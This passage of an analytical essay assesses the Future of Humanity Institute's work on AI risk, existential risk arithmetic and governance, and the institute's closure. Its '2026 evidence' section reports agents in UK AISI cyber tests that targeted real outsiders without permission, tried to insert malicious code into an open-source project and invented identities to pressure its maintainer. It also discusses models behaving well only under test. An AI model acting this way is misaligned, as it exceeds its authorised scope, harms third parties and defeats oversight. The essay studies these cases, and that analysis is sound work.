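Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of, and that the difficulty was always in shaping its goals. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, because the call is easy to program but doesn't make a powerful machine act on the answer. Someone at MIRI conceded, in a remark Barnett quotes, that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected such command of language so early.

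Barnett has the stronger argument about what MIRI had written, but it applies less to Bostrom. The machine in *Superintelligence* that wires up its sponsor's brain may fully understand that the sponsor would object. Language models contradict the book mostly on the expected order of events. This matters in practice because researchers have had years to study general systems that are too weak to take over.

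Quillette's retrospective makes a broader objection, that Bostrom treats software as if it had desires. It calls ChatGPT "a zombie librarian" and argues that code contains nothing equivalent to intent. Later systems have weakened this argument, because some programs now pursue goals through a long series of steps, which they can do whether or not they feel anything.

### Evidence from 2026

In late July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack, with the models' cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Agents tried to insert malicious code into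 an open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that they also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

The July test bears on the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. If a model that invents identities to push malicious code would also answer, when asked, that doing so is harmful, then it can produce a correct moral judgment that does not control its actions. Yudkowsky had described this gap between judgment and behavior.

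The evidence for instrumental convergence is weaker. Fake identities are a clear example of a means to an end, but the end was a task people had set, and the reported actions did not include attempts to survive or to gain lasting power. Four other incidents are even weaker evidence about the models' goals because, according to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, while a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

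The evidence on the treacherous turn is mildly reassuring. These agents misbehaved where people could catch them, long before they were strong enough to get away with it, which is the kind of early warning Garfinkel expected. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would give no such warning, and its good behaviour during tests would be weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

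### Services or agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered an alternative to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It argued that companies will build AI services because they want tasks done, and that people had wrongly pictured advanced AI as a mind with goals. In Drexler's model case, a translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, and still do nothing except translate text.

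He applied the same idea to self-improvement. AI research consists of tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate AI research too. The technology could then improve itself recursively without any single system rewriting its own code. He also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of finishing a short, limited job, for which survival and extra resources are useless. He concluded that there was remarkably little incentive to build risky agents that transform themselves.

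Sandberg supports his high opinion of the report's foresight with a single reference, to Drexler's own review of it, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). Drexler judges there that his abstract model fits the facts quite well, but admits that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He could fairly claim some successes, since AI was helping to train AI and models had learned what people approve of from large bodies of text, as he had proposed. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that companies would probably build them even though he saw no good reason to.

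*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's picture of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) erred by neglecting foundation models, which are large general models that companies adapt to particular uses. The post still accepts much of his picture. A commenter went further and argued that the field was heading towards one unified system, which would make Drexler's picture broadly wrong.

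AI's help in training AI also bears on Bostrom's claim about fast self-improvement. Drexler's review mentions language models that produced training data for other models, and AI feedback in training. In Bostrom's terms, AI was already supplying part of the optimization power (O). This doesn't show that AI had passed the crossover point, after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement, and Drexler noted that strongly recursive research had not yet occurred. Such help won't speed up research much if experiments, computing power or good ideas are the bottleneck. Even if research sped up a lot, recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of making further improvements, might rise just as quickly.

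Since 2023, companies have used autonomous agents for software jobs that last a day or more. This weakens Drexler's claim that general agents would offer nothing that services couldn't, because people evidently find it convenient to hand a whole job to one system. It doesn't refute him by itself, since his services could include agents with limited tasks, and today's agents mostly do take on assigned jobs. The AISI test is stronger evidence against him, because its agents had a limited task, a hacking challenge, and some still targeted outsiders to complete it. Drexler could reply that a well-designed task would also penalise effects outside its scope, as his report recommends. But that is an argument about how people should build agents, and his safer future depends on their doing so.

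### A race between two teams

One argument from FHI's governance work is easier to check because *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) states it in equations. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

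Suppose there are two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut merely adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two balance:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n) = 1/2.

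Each team therefore takes half of the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The paper's formulas give these risks for µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

The percentages in "Racing to the Precipice" depend on invented inputs, so only the direction of the effects matters. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, and so does better information about capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and full enmity, the leader takes 30 per cent of the possible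 precautions and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

That last case suggests a way to test the model. Suppose two AI companies have equally capable systems, know each other's progress, and both pause training to improve safety.

In the public-information version of the model in "Racing to the Precipice", near-equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race should not pause. If they did, they might mind losing to each other less than they would mind a disaster, or they might not believe that the first to arrive takes everything. The pauses might also be too short to set them back much. The model's teams choose their precautions once and learn nothing until the race is over, whereas a real company can stop when something goes wrong on the way.

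Such pauses would be evidence against the bleakest version of the racing argument. They would provide little evidence about its milder claim, that competition reduces precautions, unless researchers also knew how long each company would have paused without a rival.

### Misuse and open models

Brundage had joined FHI by 2018, when he was the first author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of the institute's 2017 workshop. He, Shahar Avin and two dozen others, including Garfinkel, looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, enable new kinds, and make attacks more effective and harder to trace. They grouped the threats as digital, physical and political, with examples such as automated phishing, drones used as weapons and convincing fake videos.

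Several of the attacks the report anticipated have happened. Hong Kong police reported in February 2024 that a finance worker had paid out about $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. The worker's employer was later identified as the engineering firm Arup. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The second case came two years after the period the report covered, but the report was right about the direction of change. Individual cases cannot show whether AI has increased crime overall. The report also assumed that a human intends each attack, but no human intended the one in AISI's test.

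Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) asked whether developers should share their work. He thought more openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals would mostly do good in the short term, but he worried about the period just before very advanced AI. If everyone can copy the leader, the leader has little time to spare and may lose the race if it takes any safety measure that causes delay. He therefore favoured openness about safety techniques and goals more clearly than openness about code or science.

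Bostrom's list does not include trained weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, though people now argue about these most. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without repeating the expensive training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A safety measure that delayed a closed model by six weeks would use up about half of that lead. Bostrom's reasoning about lost time is therefore relevant now, though no one has shown that open models have made a company cut a safety measure.

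Both papers are also relevant to open weights, since a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi before release by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That was still well above the 33 per cent its predecessor had scored.

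## Assessments by former staff, journalists and academic critics

### Fourteen ideas and how to score them

When Sandberg's Final Report appeared on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, the highest-rated comment came from Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher. He listed fourteen ideas for which he thought the institute could claim significant credit, and three fields he said it had "effectively incubated": AI governance, biological risk, and the ethics of digital minds (software that might have experiences or interests of its own).

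Anyone can check some of these ideas with a pencil. The "unilateralist's curse", described by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish a genetic sequence that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

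1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64.

A group of careful individuals can still act recklessly, and the remedy is for them to defer to one another or set up a body that decides for all of them.

Moorhouse also listed an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If nature had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of lasting that long would be

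(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006,

so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting this long is 10 per cent. Sandberg thinks the result makes a strong case that human-made risk is higher than natural risk. It caps only the natural part, though, and the size of the human-made part needs separate evidence.

A third item on the list shows why counting ideas is a poor way to judge an institute, since an idea can be original and widely used and still be mistaken. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out, so the absence of extinction from the record might make the world look safer than it is. Bostrom, Sandberg and Milan Ćirković called this the "anthropic shadow". *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a 2024 working paper by Teruji Thomas, argues that the supposed bias does not exist. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre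 for research on how to do the most good, lists the paper in its *History of GPI*.

A commenter called Arepo raised a different objection, that to an ordinary philosophy faculty Moorhouse's selection "looks like a very small list of papers" for nearly two decades. This is wrong as a complaint about output, because Moorhouse was choosing highlights and FHI published 40 journal papers in its first two years. Arepo's better point was that most of Bostrom's fame outside universities came from a handful of papers, which might not justify funding a whole institute indefinitely. Another commenter had already argued that most academic philosophy will be forgotten and that FHI's may not be, a prediction about reputation that will take decades to check.

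*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* opens with Carl Sagan's view that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. Those standards are unusually hard to meet for existential risk, where estimates are difficult to score because survival is such weak evidence. If humanity gets through the century, that will favour an estimate of one in a thousand over Ord's one in six by a factor of only 1.2 (a 99.9 per cent chance of survival against 83 per cent), and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the estimates.

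Another difficulty with macrostrategy is that one overlooked fact can reverse its advice. Bostrom told Ough that the things people don't yet know might "radically change the bottom line". Asked whether FHI had been a success, he compared it to the French Revolution and said it was too early to tell. Critics can still judge whether an argument is valid and whether it changed anyone's decisions, but no one can know whether those decisions improved the far future.

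### Values and arithmetic

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. Carla Zoe Cremer had been a research scholar at FHI. In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of future value. They argue that this definition depends on utilitarianism, transhumanism (the hope of radically improving human beings through technology) and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), and that most people do not hold these values. They also think the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

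The best reply is that people can want to prevent extinction without holding those values. Carl Shulman, who worked with Bostrom at FHI, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive now, already justifies much more spending. As a rough illustration, if a government values a life at $10 million, a 0.01-percentage-point cut in the chance that all 330 million Americans die saves 33,000 lives on average and is worth $330 billion. Somebody still has to show that a given programme would cut the risk by that much.

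The reply works for extinction but much less well for Bostrom's wider definition, which also counts a comfortable world that never reached technological maturity as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp are right that this definition rests on a contestable ideal. Their appeal to democracy is stronger for policies than for research. Voters in 2005 would hardly have chosen to fund work on superintelligence, and looking for neglected subjects means departing from what most people think important. But the lack of public agreement is a serious objection to restricting a technology for everyone's sake.

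David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, attacks the arithmetic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he supposes that every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, which is six if r is one in six. An effort that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

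f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

On these assumptions, the level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so a higher risk does not make prevention astronomically valuable, contrary to what many people assume. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century's value, because the people saved would soon face the next danger.

Ord's book *The Precipice* contains the natural answer, that the danger is unusually high now and could fall permanently if humanity learns to manage its powers. Suppose the risk in later centuries is one in 100,000. Removing a one in six risk now is then worth about 17,000 centuries. Even someone who gives this optimistic view only a 1 per cent chance should value removing the risk at roughly 170 centuries. The dispute therefore depends on whether the danger is temporary. Thorstad finds the arguments for that weak, and the 1 per cent figure is a guess.

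Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) criticizes a famous calculation by Bostrom. If Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, that makes about 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. But this is a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years, which is much harder to achieve than the small number suggests. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Anyone who puts the present risk near one in six per century would need it to fall enormously and stay low. The correction is sound, though the case for preventing extinction does not depend on Bostrom's version of the argument.

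Newspapers concentrated on FHI's ideology. Ough quotes a Guardian headline about an institute run by an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", although Musk made a single donation and Open Philanthropy gave nearly £15 million. A longer Guardian article by Andrew Anthony in April 2024 had "eugenics on steroids" in its headline. The phrase came from Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic who believes that longtermism grew out of eugenic thinking. FHI did have links to transhumanism, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the institute's first large project was on enhancement. But an argument's origin doesn't determine whether it is sound, and the case against nuclear war or engineered pandemics doesn't depend on enhancement. Torres's criticism is more relevant to FHI's picture of a good future, because readers who don't want posthuman descendants may not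 regard their absence as a catastrophe.

Cremer told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was "of low quality". She objects to treating risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely and endangers everyone while only a few people profit. FHI's members usually replied that a small institute would achieve little soon by tackling such root causes. That is a fair defence of its priorities, but it doesn't show that treating the risks separately gives accurate estimates. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another think tank, was kinder. He thought FHI, with its years of study, compared well with famous commentators who write about humanity's fate without acquiring much expertise.

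### Influence

FHI's clearest offshoot is the Centre for the Governance of AI, the independent organisation that Dafoe's team became when it left the university. No one disputes that causal link. It is much less certain that the wider field depended on FHI. Ough thinks AI governance would have developed anyway, though later and with fewer skilled people. That seems plausible, but no one can test what would have happened if Bostrom had never met James Martin.

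FHI's influence through its alumni is harder to judge. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards those they prefer. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The main paper on the method came from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. FHI may have shaped these researchers' interests, but it may also have hired people who were already moving towards this work. FHI's role is easier to show for a test of whether language models tell the truth. Owain Evans built it with two FHI research scholars, and leading developers adopted it.

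Politicians have noticed FHI too. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly in 2021, but this does not show that he accepted Ord's ranking of risks. The speech was mainly about climate change, which Ord ranks far below AI. Sandberg also cites *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience that FHI members helped to write and a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. To show that the report affected policy, he would need to identify a decision that officials changed because of it.

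The word "superintelligence" is even harder to trace. Bostrom's bestseller did much to spread it, but he didn't coin it, and AI companies now use it often. Meta named a division after it in 2025. A politician who uses the word could easily have picked it up from the companies, and nobody has supplied evidence that it came from FHI.

Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough points out that Altman and others might have been less aware of the technology's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The book may have done harm by helping to start the race it warned against, and good by making the people racing more careful. No one has measured either effect.

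### Why the institute closed

Sandberg attributes the closure to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, wrote on the forum that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Flynn once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He confirmed that a colleague had worked 21- and 22-hour days for weeks. He was grateful for such sacrifices but wanted to discourage anyone from repeating them, because they had done terrible damage to people's health and family lives.

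Ough's reporting gives more support to the faculty's side. FHI's staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of Outlook, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that they had forgotten to cancel. These are petty matters, but Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, described a deeper mismatch. He said that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became faculty chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, so almost all the public testimony comes from FHI's side.

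Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI for several years, puts more of the blame on its director, Nick Bostrom. A commenter had suggested jealousy, parasitic bureaucracy and "garden variety incompetence" at Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he would expect the biggest single cause to be garden variety incompetence by Bostrom, in his handling of relations with the faculty. He also criticised the habit of praising administrators for overwork instead of fixing its cause, which he thought would have been possible early on. His account deserves weight because he had dealt with the faculty himself and believed he had partly repaired the relationship for a time.

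Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made similar criticisms when he resigned in August 2021. His letter, which Ough read, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The hiring freeze had already begun in late 2020, so the letter did not cause it.

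The dates also limit the importance of a racist email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. It became public in January 2023, more than two years into the freeze. The university suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with the closure and that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. The affair damaged FHI's reputation and deprived it of leadership for months when it was already fragile, so it may have made a rescue harder. In a public statement printed in the Oxford Times, Oxford recognised FHI's "important contribution" but gave no specific reason for closing it.

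Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and friend of Sandberg, speculates that FHI's ideas may have contributed to its troubles. Someone who believes that a one in a million reduction in the chance of doom is hugely important may find it "almost perverse" to argue for the work by normal academic standards, and may neglect the rituals on which good relations depend. This fits the accounts of Ough and Ó hÉigeartaigh, though Häggström based it mainly on introspection.

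One participant told Ough that at a brainstorming session in 2019, many FHI members listed administrative trouble as a threat to the institute's existence, and some specifically named a hiring freeze. Members later discussed appointing a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university, but they did none of these, partly because they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

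Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, which was "more academically legible" and had survived in the same faculty. The comparison soon went out of date, because the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. Its history page gives no reason. It had published widely in peer-reviewed journals and run 20 academic workshops, so conventional scholarship did not guarantee survival. Without knowing who decided to close it, nobody can use its closure to show that the faculty was at fault for FHI's closure or that FHI was not.

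### Advice to successors

Sandberg advises anyone founding a similar institute to seek long-term funding with few restrictions rather than large sums. FHI's early years support this advice, since its researchers had to take on less relevant projects to pay the bills. But the £13.3 million grant of 2018 was both large and flexible, and much of it went unspent because the institute couldn't hire. Ough adds that the mismatch with the faculty grew as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. A successor would need its host's written agreement on hiring and spending as much as the money itself. When Jan Kulveit wanted to expand FHI's pandemic forecasts before the second wave, a donor offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

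Sandberg's advice to choose neglected topics is hard to apply, because most are neglected for good reason and he offers no way to recognise the exceptions beyond courage and wise investment. His support for mixing disciplines is better founded, since the work on extinction rates, insurance and AI needed people from several fields. But the mix was awkward to maintain within a philosophy faculty. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines, and it ended up with more non-philosophers than philosophers. Mixed training also did not prevent the shared view of the future that Sandberg later worried about.

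Sandberg's most disputed recommendation is to hire people on two- or three-year contracts. He argues that the university made dismissal almost impossible, so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates and kept out careerists. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, objected on the forum that short contracts also keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. He wrote that refusing to take that risk does not make someone a careerist. Another commenter thought the insecurity harmed people's mental health, and suggested founding such institutes outside universities, with reasonable job security.

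In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg partly concedes the objection, writing that short contracts were "not great career-wise" and "really bit us once we could not hire". He estimates that FHI extended about 30 per cent of first contracts. At that rate, a group of 40 people on first contracts would shrink to 12 within three years if nobody new could join. Short contracts kept FHI flexible while it was growing, but they also let a hiring freeze shrink it without any dismissals. Using short contracts for untested juniors, with a secure core of senior staff, would keep most of the benefit at less risk.

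Sandberg's advice to add structure as an institute grows is the least disputed. Cotton-Barratt's letter and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments both support it, and FHI's leaders considered a version of it when they discussed handing management to a chief executive. The AI governance team solved the problem differently, by leaving the university. Sandberg reports that it has had great success outside, although it left with a reputation, a network and trained staff that it had built there.
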